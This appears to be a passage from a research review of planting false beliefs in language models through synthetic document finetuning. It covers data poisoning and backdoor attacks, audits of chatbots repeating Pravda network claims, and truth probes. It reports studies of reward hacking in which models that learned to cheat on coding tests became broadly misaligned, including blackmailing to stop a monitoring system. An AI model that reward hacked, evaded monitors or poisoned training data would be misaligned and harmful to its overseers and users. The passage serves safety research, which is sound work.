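*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) examines methods that replace unwanted knowledge with invented alternatives, and reports that the invented samples can begin to contradict one another as their number increases. The hardest contradictions to find are spread across several samples. For example, each document about the inverse cube law could be consistent on its own, while several together imply two different lengths for the year. A model trained on such a set could show uncertainty about the planted fact because its fabricated sources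 conflict, and an experimenter could easily mistake that uncertainty for a sign that the model still knows the true fact.

To test the effect of document diversity, Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the planted fact nearly as well as models trained on more diverse documents. But greater diversity considerably improved performance on indirect questions, where the model had to use the fact to estimate a quantity or work out a consequence.

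This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues earlier found that training on one million tokens of paraphrases was about as effective as training on one million tokens of revised documents. They compared scores on a test in which the model sees both the true and the false account and picks the more likely one. Such a test is poorly suited to detecting whether a planted fact has changed the model's related knowledge. Any claim that a model has fully absorbed a planted fact depends as much on the test questions as on the training.

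### Predicting which facts will take

How well a model takes up a false fact depends more on the fact's plausibility than on any detail of the documents' style. Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of measuring plausibility before training, using their 24 false facts.

One predictor was the untrained model's rating of each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), which predicted uptake rather weakly. The other came from the probabilities the model gave to the true and false options in multiple-choice questions. The false option's probability is divided by the sum of the two, so hypothetical probabilities of 0.03 for the false option and 0.57 for the true one give a normalised value of 0.03/0.60 = 0.05. The average logarithm of this value reached an r² near 0.6 on most measures, meaning that a simple S-shaped curve accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts.

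A model's stated opinion of a claim was thus a worse guide than the probabilities behind its answers. This matters when researchers ask a model whether it has been misled, since they are relying on the same sort of stated opinion. The remaining 40 per cent of the variation also matters, and with only 24 facts the estimate is uncertain.

The plausibility effect may arise because the model learns egregious claims less well, or because it learns them well but answers from older knowledge that the training failed to displace. The correlation fits both explanations, but they have different implications for detection, because the model would hold two competing answers only under the second.

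### Learning a fact and memorising a text

A model can answer questions about a fabricated document because it has learned what the document claims, or because it can reproduce the wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built to separate the two. It uses "verbatim memorisation" for exact reproduction of training text, and "factual memorisation" for the ability to use a text's content in new wording. A model may also pick up the style of its training text without the content.

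GPT-4o wrote short premises for fictional events and expanded each into an outline with invented people and places. From each outline, it wrote documents in five styles: news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post. It also wrote questions about the documents. For their multiple-choice tests, the researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o failed to answer correctly without the document. Because the events are fictional, a model has no existing beliefs about them to overcome, as with facts from after its training cutoff. The dataset therefore cannot show how false claims displace true ones.

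Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent web text. To measure verbatim memorisation, they gave each model the beginning of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. After repeated passes, the models could do this for documents in the training set, but almost never for documents they had not seen. Accuracy on questions also improved, but the conditions that favoured exact recall did not always favour learning the facts. When the researchers raised the share of fiction to 50 or 100 per cent, the models seemed to memorise the wording without a visible period of generalisation first.

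SDF uses a half-and-half mixture and does generalise. The difference is probably due to repetition. A standard SDF run shows the model 40,000 different documents once each, whereas a small set of fictional documents that fills half of every batch repeats very quickly. But repetition alone can't be enough to prevent generalisation, since the smaller repeated sets used by Slocum and colleagues still planted plausible facts.

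The structured outlines state the facts most compactly but produced the smallest gain in question answering. The more varied documents did better. This agrees with the diversity results from SDF, although a different group did this work, using unfinetuned base models and facts that don't contradict anything.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that some of their results suggest the models relied on the general character of the fictional data instead of individual facts. A model might choose the right option in a multiple-choice question because it sounds like a name GPT-4o would invent. The same worry applies to SDF when one language model writes both the documents and the test questions.

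### Which fabricated facts last

Wang and colleagues finetuned their SDF models again on transcripts of mathematical reasoning unrelated to the planted claims, and the models' belief in those claims did not decrease.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) studied how long planted facts persist, over a longer period and across different kinds of text. It introduced Outlandish, a collection of paragraph-length false facts, each with several associations that contradict common knowledge. The researchers inserted these paragraphs during training and then let ordinary training continue. They also inserted mundane versions, which conflict with nothing, and jumbled versions. The conflicting facts persisted for tens of thousands of further updates, longer than either the mundane or the jumbled versions.

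Surprise alone doesn't seem to explain this. Unexpected text tends to change the weights more, because the loss on a token is −log p, which is 0.7 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for one it gave 0.001. But jumbled text is also unexpected, and it faded sooner. Perhaps a text has to surprise the model and also make enough sense to connect with things the model already represents.

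The Outlandish result only appears to conflict with the SDF finding that the least plausible facts are the hardest to plant, because the two lines of work measure different things. SDF researchers test whether a model will assert and use a claim that contradicts its older knowledge. The Outlandish study measured how long an inserted text went on affecting the model. A bizarre claim could have a lasting effect on a model that still gives the true answer whenever the two directly conflict.

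The 2024 study also found that conflicting facts caused "priming", in which the model brings new material into contexts where it does not belong. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studied this with 1,320 Outlandish texts and found that the probability the model gave to a text's key words before learning them predicted the amount of priming. Adding intermediate wording to the text or discarding part of each weight update reduced priming by 50 to 95 per cent, while the model still learned the new information.

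Priming is unintended, but it can help someone inspecting a model detect planted facts. If a model keeps mentioning frozen butter in unrelated conversations, that shows it was trained on a lot of text about frozen butter. The countermeasures suppress this clue but leave the planted fact in place, so the absence of off-topic mentions is poor evidence that a model has no planted facts.

### When the developer does not know

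Results from SDF don't necessarily apply to data poisoning, because SDF researchers choose the model and control the whole training mixture. They can supply thousands of false documents with no true ones beside them. Someone who poisons a dataset usually controls only a few pages in an enormous corpus, and truthful pages on the same subject may far outnumber the false ones. The developer of a poisoned model also doesn't know which claims to check.

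Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied how the balance of true and false statements in training text affects what a model learns. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 items, such as the fastest animal or the year the First World War ended. Each item had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one (cheetah and tiger, 1918 and 1922). The text came in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. The wrong answer appeared in 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the statements, and the correct answer in the rest.

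They measured the model's preference as

ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(wrong answer | question).

A negative value means the model gives the falsehood a higher probability than the truth. If it gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.15 (again, invented numbers), ΔLL is log 4, or about 1.4.

| Share of false statements | Poisoned responses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
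| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of ambiguous answers stayed fairly steady across these conditions, mostly between 25 and 35 per cent, so the models switched answers without becoming noticeably less decided. The study's abstract reports flip rates above 55 per cent for poisoning levels of "50–100%", but in the detailed results only the two highest settings reach that rate.

The change was often abrupt and came after long stretches of stability. When every statement was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or some 100,000 tokens. That is around 2,000 tokens for each of the 52 items, compared with at least a million for a single claim in SDF. The comparison is loose because these models were much smaller, and because a model can come to prefer "tiger" to "cheetah" in a short answer long before it will reason from the claim.

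Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems to conflict with the idea that well-established knowledge is harder to change. However, they chose only credible wrong answers, so the study did not test any claim as implausible as the inverse cube law.

Copying activations from the unpoisoned model into the poisoned one at a late layer restored the correct preference for up to 56.8 per cent of poisoned items. This doesn't show that the poisoned model still had the right answer, because the copied activations may have supplied it. The mask that recovered old answers from edited models is better evidence that the original knowledge survives, since it only deleted weights.

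Even the lowest setting in this experiment, one false statement in ten, is a far larger share than an outsider could normally achieve. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic proportion in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models produced more harmful medical statements. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem. The effect on a narrow topic probably depends on the share of false text among the documents about that topic, which can be high even when its share of the whole corpus is tiny.

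Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, which might remove the falsehoods. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, then trained the models as assistants in the usual way. Three of their four attacks persisted. One of these, which they call belief manipulation, biased the models' answers about particular products and facts for all users, without needing a trigger phrase.

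Percentages may also be the wrong way to measure planted documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to compromise models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Nothing the models had already learned conflicted with this conditioned response, whereas a false claim about the world has to compete with every true document on the subject, and the number of those grows with the corpus. The finding is a good reason to doubt that size alone protects a model, but it does not establish that 250 documents can change what a model believes.

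### Planted pages and deployed chatbots

The best-known real case involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages on a very large scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false narratives from the network in about a third of their answers to its test questions. But when Alyukov and colleagues (2025) audited four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, mostly on questions for which better sources were scarce. The choice of questions explains at least some of the gap between the two audits.

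Neither audit establishes that the models learned the claims in training. Chatbots with web search fetch pages while they answer and add the text to the context, so they can repeat a false claim that isn't stored in the weights. A link to a Pravda page in the answer is good evidence of retrieval, but the model may also have seen the claim in training. An answer without a link could come from retrieval or training.

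An auditor can partly determine whether a false claim came from search or from training. If the claim first appeared online after the model's training data ended, the model can only have retrieved it. For older claims, the auditor can turn search off and ask again, if the company offers the model without search. If the false answer persists, it probably came from training, though the model might also have guessed or learned the claim from another site. Settling that would require access to the training data or to a version of the model trained without the suspect pages. Outsiders generally have neither for commercial chatbots.

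## How planted facts hold up under questioning

The audits of Pravda claims recorded how chatbots answered individual questions. A model that repeats a falsehood once may still retract it when first challenged, or fail to apply it in tasks where it is relevant. Slocum and colleagues tested for both with 24 false facts, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other plausibility categories. They planted one fact at a time, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using prompting, weight editing or SDF, and compared the results.

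For prompting, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the user's question), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. They used AlphaEdit for weight editing and the standard 40,000 documents for SDF.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method links one subject to one object and cannot encode a story several paragraphs long. The researchers had to split each universe context into single sentences and edit those in. One planted fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context changes the vector that AlphaEdit uses as the key, because that vector encodes everything in the sentence up to that point. Using more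 rewordings of each sentence did not consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore much weaker evidence about the single associations it was designed to edit than about narratives.

### Putting the fact to use

The generality tests use only indirect questions and tasks about the planted fact. In the downstream tasks, the model does a job the fact should affect, such as making a web page with a cake recipe. Questions about causal implications ask the model about a consequence of the fact, such as which heat precautions a commercial bakery needs. For a Fermi estimate, the model makes a rough calculation from several guessed quantities, at least one of which would change if the planted fact were true.

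These estimates can be very indirect. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model cited invented brain-scan studies as a cause of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the planted effect but estimated $23 million, while the edited model did not mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The total is a poor guide to belief, since the prompted and edited models gave nearly the same figure although only the prompted one had used the planted fact. Claude 4 Sonnet instead graded the answers on whether they included details that belong only to the false account.

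On the downstream tasks, prompted and SDF models usually acted on the planted fact, except when it was egregious. They also applied it to indirectly related questions. For example, learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. AlphaEdit mostly failed on these tests. Although the SDF training documents were only in English, the models gave the planted answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

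Prompting does well on these tests, even though it only puts the false claim in the model's context and leaves the weights unchanged. So even if a model uses a false claim widely, that doesn't prove the claim has replaced what the model knew.

### Challenging the fact

The robustness tests started with an open question, such as what happened to the Kansas amendment, and then pushed the model to question the planted fact. In one condition, the researchers warned the model in the system prompt that it had just learned something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model read a text consistent with the planted fact and had to identify what was false in it. The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the planted fact over four turns.

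| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences, estimates | Usually uses the fact | Mostly fails | Usually uses the fact |
| Warning about false training | Large drop | Fails | Slight drop |
| Critique of a text | Large drop | Fails | Keeps all but the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the fact | Fails | Keeps most facts, but not some egregious ones |

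In reality, 59 per cent of Kansas voters rejected the amendment. After the warning, the prompted and edited models said it had failed, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52 to 48. In the critique, the prompted model corrected the result and gave the real percentage. The researchers had told the SDF model that the text came from another model with false beliefs, but it raised a minor point about whether courts had previously blocked a six-week abortion ban, and then said again that the amendment had passed.

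The debate transcript is less impressive than the score because Claude never mentioned the real result. It argued instead that such a narrow majority could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, but a narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment. The SDF model answered with details about rural turnout from its universe context. When the researchers raised a stronger objection by pointing out facts that contradict the planted one, SDF models still tended to find some vague way to accept both. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses did not reduce belief, nor did describing SDF in the system prompt.

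Egregious false facts were consistently the hardest to get the model to accept. Neither prompting nor SDF did well on them when the researchers showed the model the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. Adding a persuasive system prompt to an SDF model even made it less likely to accept an egregious fact.

Robustness scores are hard to interpret without knowing how easily the same pressure would dislodge belief in a true fact. Slocum and colleagues made that comparison in one experiment. When they gave SDF models the true account as though it had come from a web search, belief in the planted facts fell substantially. But when they gave the original Llama the false account in the same way, it adopted the falsehood, and for most categories it did so about as often as the SDF models had returned to the truth. Planted and genuine facts were therefore about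 equally fragile on this test, and the SDF models' return to the truth doesn't by itself show that they had known it all along.

### Using a law and rejecting it

Slocum and colleagues' gravity model rejects the inverse cube law when it critiques a text, but it solves physics problems with

F = Gm₁m₂/r³,

so doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four.

The critique may be the model's real opinion, and the calculations a habit it learned later. The inverse square law appears throughout ordinary training data, and the masking experiments on edited models showed that an old answer can survive underneath a new one. But an instruction to find what is false also encourages criticism, and a model that has to name something may pick whichever claim has the least support elsewhere in its training. A researcher could measure this effect by giving the model texts that state true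 laws, with the same instruction, and counting how often it calls those laws false. That would be the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Kansas model also had to look for an error and still missed the planted one.

A model can use the false inverse cube law of gravity in a textbook problem just by substituting one formula for another, so its calculations don't settle whether it has fully accepted the law. A model that had would also change what it says about the planets. For a circular orbit, the length of a year would be proportional to the square of the distance from the Sun, rather than to the distance to the power 1.5, as it is under the real law. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years instead of about 12. A universe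 context (the description of the fictional world that the training documents are based on) can explain away a few such conflicts, but gravity has too many consequences for anyone to cover them all.

If belief is a stable pattern of assertion, inference and action, neither response shows what this model believes about gravity, because the task determines which of the two answers it gives. The critique is better evidence of whether the model can distinguish the planted law from the real one, since a model that had lost the real law would probably not single out the planted one as wrong. But the model seems to compare the two laws only when the task calls for it.

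### More reasoning and larger models

If the true answer is still available, longer reasoning might bring it out. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They used two egregious facts, two subtle ones and two from before the cutoff, and lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought;
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles;
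- telling the model to think aloud for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day;
- forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens, by cutting off long reasoning and blocking the token that ends short reasoning.

In every condition, the researchers told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether anything contradicted it. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the planted facts. Qwen usually kept the answer it gave early in its reasoning, and switched in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. When it switched, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on plausible ones.

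This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The experiment stopped at about 1,200 tokens because Qwen only repeated itself beyond that point, while current reasoning models can work productively for far longer. The inverse cube law was not among the six facts. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training for reasoning gives models no incentive to question firmly held beliefs. If so, a model could be able to reject a planted fact but fail to do so because it has never learned to look for errors in its own knowledge. Developers could train models to look for such errors, and the result might then be very different.

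Slocum and colleagues planted six false facts in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models scored as high as smaller ones, or higher, on tests of belief in these facts. Scores on open questions were already near the maximum, so the increase appeared when models had to choose between the true and false answers or compare the two full accounts. The researchers think larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning data.

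The researchers developed their procedure on Llama 3 70B, which also scored highest, so some of its success may come from tuning the method to that model. Gemma, and Qwen 3 with reasoning turned off, sometimes scored about 20 per cent lower on the two comparison tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models took up the facts very well, and the largest did best. The researchers had to train these models on conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train on plain documents. These results give no reason to expect that size alone will protect a model from planted facts. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before answering, so the experiments leave open what the strongest reasoning models of 2026 would do.

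### How the scoring affects the results

Most of these percentages depend on how the grader is told to treat unclear answers, which differs between tests. For Fermi estimates, an answer that mentions neither the true nor the false details counts as ambiguous, and the researchers exclude it. For causal implications, the same kind of answer counts as agreeing with the truth. Suppose a hypothetical model gives 100 answers, of which 20 use planted details, 10 use true ones and 70 use neither. The share counted as agreeing with the planted fact would be 67% under the Fermi rule (20 of 30) and 20% under the causal rule (20 of 100).

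| Scoring rule | Answers counted | Planted-belief rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out answers with neither | 30 | 20/30 ≈ 67% |
| Count answers with neither as true | 100 | 20/100 = 20% |

Either rule is defensible, but the same behaviour could score 67 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on another. Comparing methods within a single test is safer, although if a method makes the model vaguer, more of its answers will still be left out.

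The experiments used Claude models at nearly every stage. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote most of the training documents, and Claude 4 Sonnet both graded the answers and argued in the debates. If Claude models tend to treat certain phrasing as a sign of confident knowledge, this could raise scores without anyone noticing.

A high score on planted facts about events after the model's training cutoff may have little to do with the finetuning. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted versions in which they had not happened. The planted version was often more plausible, so the original Llama already agreed with it much of the time. The original model also refused to answer half of the open questions about these events, compared with 20 per cent for the finetuned models, and the reported rates cover only the answers it gave.

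Two of the after-cutoff "falsehoods" in the published list of facts are true or nearly true. One is that attacks in June 2025 killed or injured Minnesota lawmakers, including Melissa Hortman and John Hoffman, which did happen. The other is that police detained the mayor of Istanbul on 15 March 2025, four days before the real detention. The full universe contexts may contain more substantial falsehoods than these one-line summaries, but as listed, the two facts hardly test whether a model will believe something untrue.

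### Belief and pretence

A model that pretends to believe a false claim would pass many of the same tests as one that does believe it. When Slocum and colleagues told the original Llama to pretend that a false account was true, it scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered both answers. It did badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, but the scores of models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) barely changed. The researchers take this as a sign that SDF models are not just pretending.

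An independent replication on the same Llama model weakens that argument. When a short prompt told the model to pretend that honey spoils quickly, it scored 100 per cent on all four measures of direct belief. The score stayed close to 100 per cent when the prompt also included the warning about false finetuning. A pretending model's response to scrutiny may therefore depend on how the prompt balances the instruction to pretend against the warning. If so, a model that still asserts a planted fact after the warning provides only weak evidence that it believes the fact.

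A more informative test puts the pretence in conflict with something else the model has learned to do. Slocum and colleagues placed models in situations where giving the planted answer would cause harm, which their safety training discourages. For subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model gave the planted answer much less often than the SDF model did, so role-play is a poor explanation for SDF's success with those facts. A safe answer is weaker evidence that a model doesn't believe the planted fact, because the model may be responding to the danger whatever it believes.

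### When stated acceptance does not carry over

All the tests so far examine a model's answers and actions after it has learned the planted fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examines how a planted belief affects later learning. It focuses on reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned much more broadly, including by cooperating with malicious users and undermining oversight. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented this broader misalignment.

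Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws. They then adapted Slocum and colleagues' tests of direct belief, generality and robustness, and the results suggested that the planting had worked. The model accepted the new view far more often than the original Llama did, even in a debate, and approved more of its own reward-hacking outputs.

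The models then went through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They worked on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code, and the prompt included hints about both tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100 per cent of the time.

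Jose and Stastny measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being deployed, or frame a colleague for a financial violation. The SDF models that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs. Models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. So the documents made misalignment worse. Inoculation prompting in the same environment kept it close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

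Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. SDF alone raised the score on the monitoring scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Excluding that scenario gives a fairer measure of the later training's effect.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
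| Llama after SDF | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

When the researchers fixed the environment's flaws to make cheating impossible, the SDF model reached only 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to cheat.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad intentions, presumably from pretraining. SDF changed what the model said about hacking without removing that association, and documents that discuss reward hacking and alignment together may even have strengthened it. To test this explanation, they wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models that reward hack also judge actions by their consequences, an association the original Llama did not seem to have. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents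 nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. This resembles the plausibility effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, where SDF also worked best when the planted claims conflicted little with what the model had already learned.

Another possible explanation is that the model sincerely accepted the document but still regarded unreported cheating as misconduct, and generalised from it accordingly. In the sample document that Jose and Stastny print, a good AI system finds loopholes and tells its developers about them. During reinforcement learning, the model exploited loopholes to pass the tests, and nothing rewarded it for reporting them. By contrast, the inoculation prompt directly stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour "in this case". The researchers acknowledge that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They also used only one model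 and one environment, and the belief is largely a value judgement, so the result may not apply to a claim about Kansas or Roman concrete.

Other 2026 studies that Jose and Stastny review had mixed results. Li and colleagues found that synthetic documents linking unrelated traits, such as pro-American values and a preference for certain cheeses, could steer what a model learned from later training. But Khursheed and colleagues found that adding SDF to training on example conversations did not improve alignment. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on documents about aligned behaviour raised scores in situations similar to those in the documents, but the gains often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training for reasoning.

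## Whether planted facts are represented as true

Jose and Stastny's model endorsed the planted view of reward hacking in conversation, but its later behaviour did not follow from that view. Because a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it has learned, researchers also look for evidence in its activations, mainly with truth probes. The examples used to train a probe limit how informative its readings are.

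### Building a truth probe

A researcher starts with statements already known to be true or false, such as "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is in Peru". For each one, the probe applies the logistic formula given earlier to the activation vector h:

P(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Logistic regression searches for the direction w and offset b that minimise

−Σ [y log P(true) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(true))],

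where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Giving a true statement a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this total. Giving a false statement the same probability adds 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe. It averages the vectors of the true statements to get μ₁ and those of the false statements to get μ₀, and takes the difference as its direction:

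w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The two methods can disagree when something besides truth varies in the training data. Suppose an invented model has only two numbers in each activation vector. Truth changes the first number by t, which is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and sentence length adds some amount f to both numbers, giving (t + f, f). If long and short sentences are equally common among truths and falsehoods, the averages for the two groups differ by (2, 0), so the mass-mean probe uses only the first number. It still misclassifies some sentences, because a large f can outweigh t. Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), which classifies every training sentence correctly because (t + f) − f = t. In a second dataset, length might have no effect while some other property adds g to the second number, giving (t, g). The mass-mean direction still works there because it ignores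 the second number, but the logistic direction gives t − g, which is wrong for a true statement whenever g is greater than 1.

Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes identified truth directions better than other linear methods, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. They also had causal evidence, because shifting a model's activations along a truth direction changed how the model judged a statement.

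### How well truth probes transfer

Later researchers have found that truth probes transfer unevenly to new material. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examines Llama 3.3 70B, the model in which Slocum and colleagues planted most of their facts. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on data like their training data and transferred well between five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, did not transfer to those five types. Probes trained on one form of lying scored about 0.28 on those types, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

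Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. Such a probe would call "Madrid is not in Peru" false. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Unfamiliar wording also makes probes less accurate. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.98 on four datasets got steadily worse as the researchers reworded the statements to look less like ordinary text, even for questions the model answered correctly.

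A truth probe can also fail because the model doesn't know the answer. In the small models studied in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact, where the models often knew the fact, and 0.656 on the more ambiguous TruthfulQA. When the models didn't know the fact, true and false statements overlapped.

A probe's reading of one claim can change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answer, froze it, and tracked its reading after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model ended up keeping. A truth probe may therefore partly measure which answer the model currently favours.

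### The standard probe on planted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic probe on layer 35 of 80 in the edited Llama 70B. They used 200 questions built from DBpedia, a database of facts about real-world entities. Each question described something, such as the Colombian airline Líneas Aéreas La Urraca, and offered two categories for it. The probe learned to tell the correct choice from the incorrect one. They also checked that the probe worked on simple statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

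They then wrote 40 multiple-choice questions for each planted fact, with the planted answer and the true answer as the two options. Completing each question with each option gave one false statement and one true one. A planted fact passed if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

For most facts planted by prompting or synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the planted claim looked true in the model's representations and the fact it displaced looked false. This is a stronger result than finding only that the planted claim looked true, since the model could have represented both as true. The main exceptions were the most egregious planted facts.

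However, the prompted models also passed, although their weights had not changed and they often gave up the false claim when challenged. The probe may be detecting the answer the model is currently set to give. The format makes this more likely. Each statement ends in a single letter, and the activations at "B" could encode whether the model would have picked B. A model that has learned to pick the planted answer would then pass whether or not it represents the claim as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity. If the answer a model is supposed to give always matches the truth in the probe's training data, the probe can't learn to distinguish them. It can then fail when the two differ, even though the activations still encode the truth linearly.

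Slocum and colleagues tested the probe with the warning about false finetuning in the prompt. Its belief rate dropped more for prompted models than for SDF models, which matches how the models behaved. When the statements were ordinary chat answers instead of letters, the planted facts scored only moderately well. The probe also classified many false answers as true in the original model, so it probably doesn't work well in that format. The chat data may be flawed too, because the paper's example names the inverse square law but gives the formula for the inverse cube law. This could be a typing error in the paper, but if the data contain such answers, they fit neither the true account nor the planted one.

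### Searching for a direction that gives planted facts away

A planted fact can resemble true statements in general and still have some feature that distinguishes it. To look for one, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 20 more facts that they did not plant. They trained the model on 40,000 fabricated documents per planted fact, or 1.6 million in total. To save computing time, they used this smaller model and left out the usual web pages.

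Their adversarial probe reads layer 15 of 32, and its labels follow the real world regardless of what the documents claimed.

1. Set aside one of the 60 facts.
2. For the other 59, label the true answers true and the false answers false, including the false answers that the documents taught.
3. Fit a single direction to all of these labels.
4. Test that direction on the fact set aside, then repeat with each of the others.

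Leaving a whole fact out of the probe's training data keeps the probe from learning to associate methane and Roman concrete with "false". To identify the Roman concrete claim as false, the probe has to use something that the claim shares with other falsehoods and that true claims lack.

| Category | Standard probe, 70B model | Adversarial probe, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff | Mostly reads the planted fact as true | Misses all of them |
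| Before-cutoff | Mostly reads the planted fact as true | Misses three of five |
| Subtle | Mostly reads the planted fact as true | Mostly catches them |
| Egregious | Rejects the most egregious | Mostly catches them |

So a planted falsehood can pass the standard probe and still be distinguishable from genuine knowledge.

The 20 planted truths are needed as a control to show whether a probe detects falsehood or only that a claim was planted. A probe that flags every planted claim and nothing else would catch all 20 planted falsehoods, but it would also flag all 20 planted truths. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate among planted claims would both be 100%, so it could not tell the false ones from the true ones.

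Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment without training the probe on the planted truths. The probe was then better at distinguishing the before-cutoff facts from true statements, although two of the five still looked largely like true statements, and all the after-cutoff facts still passed as true. The improvement probably came from traces left by the fabricated documents. These traces don't themselves indicate whether a statement is true, but a capable model that knew about SDF could use them to work out which of its beliefs to distrust.

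### What the adversarial probe picked up

To interpret the direction, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a feature that tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, and aᵢ is how strongly it responds. Substituting this sum into the probe gives

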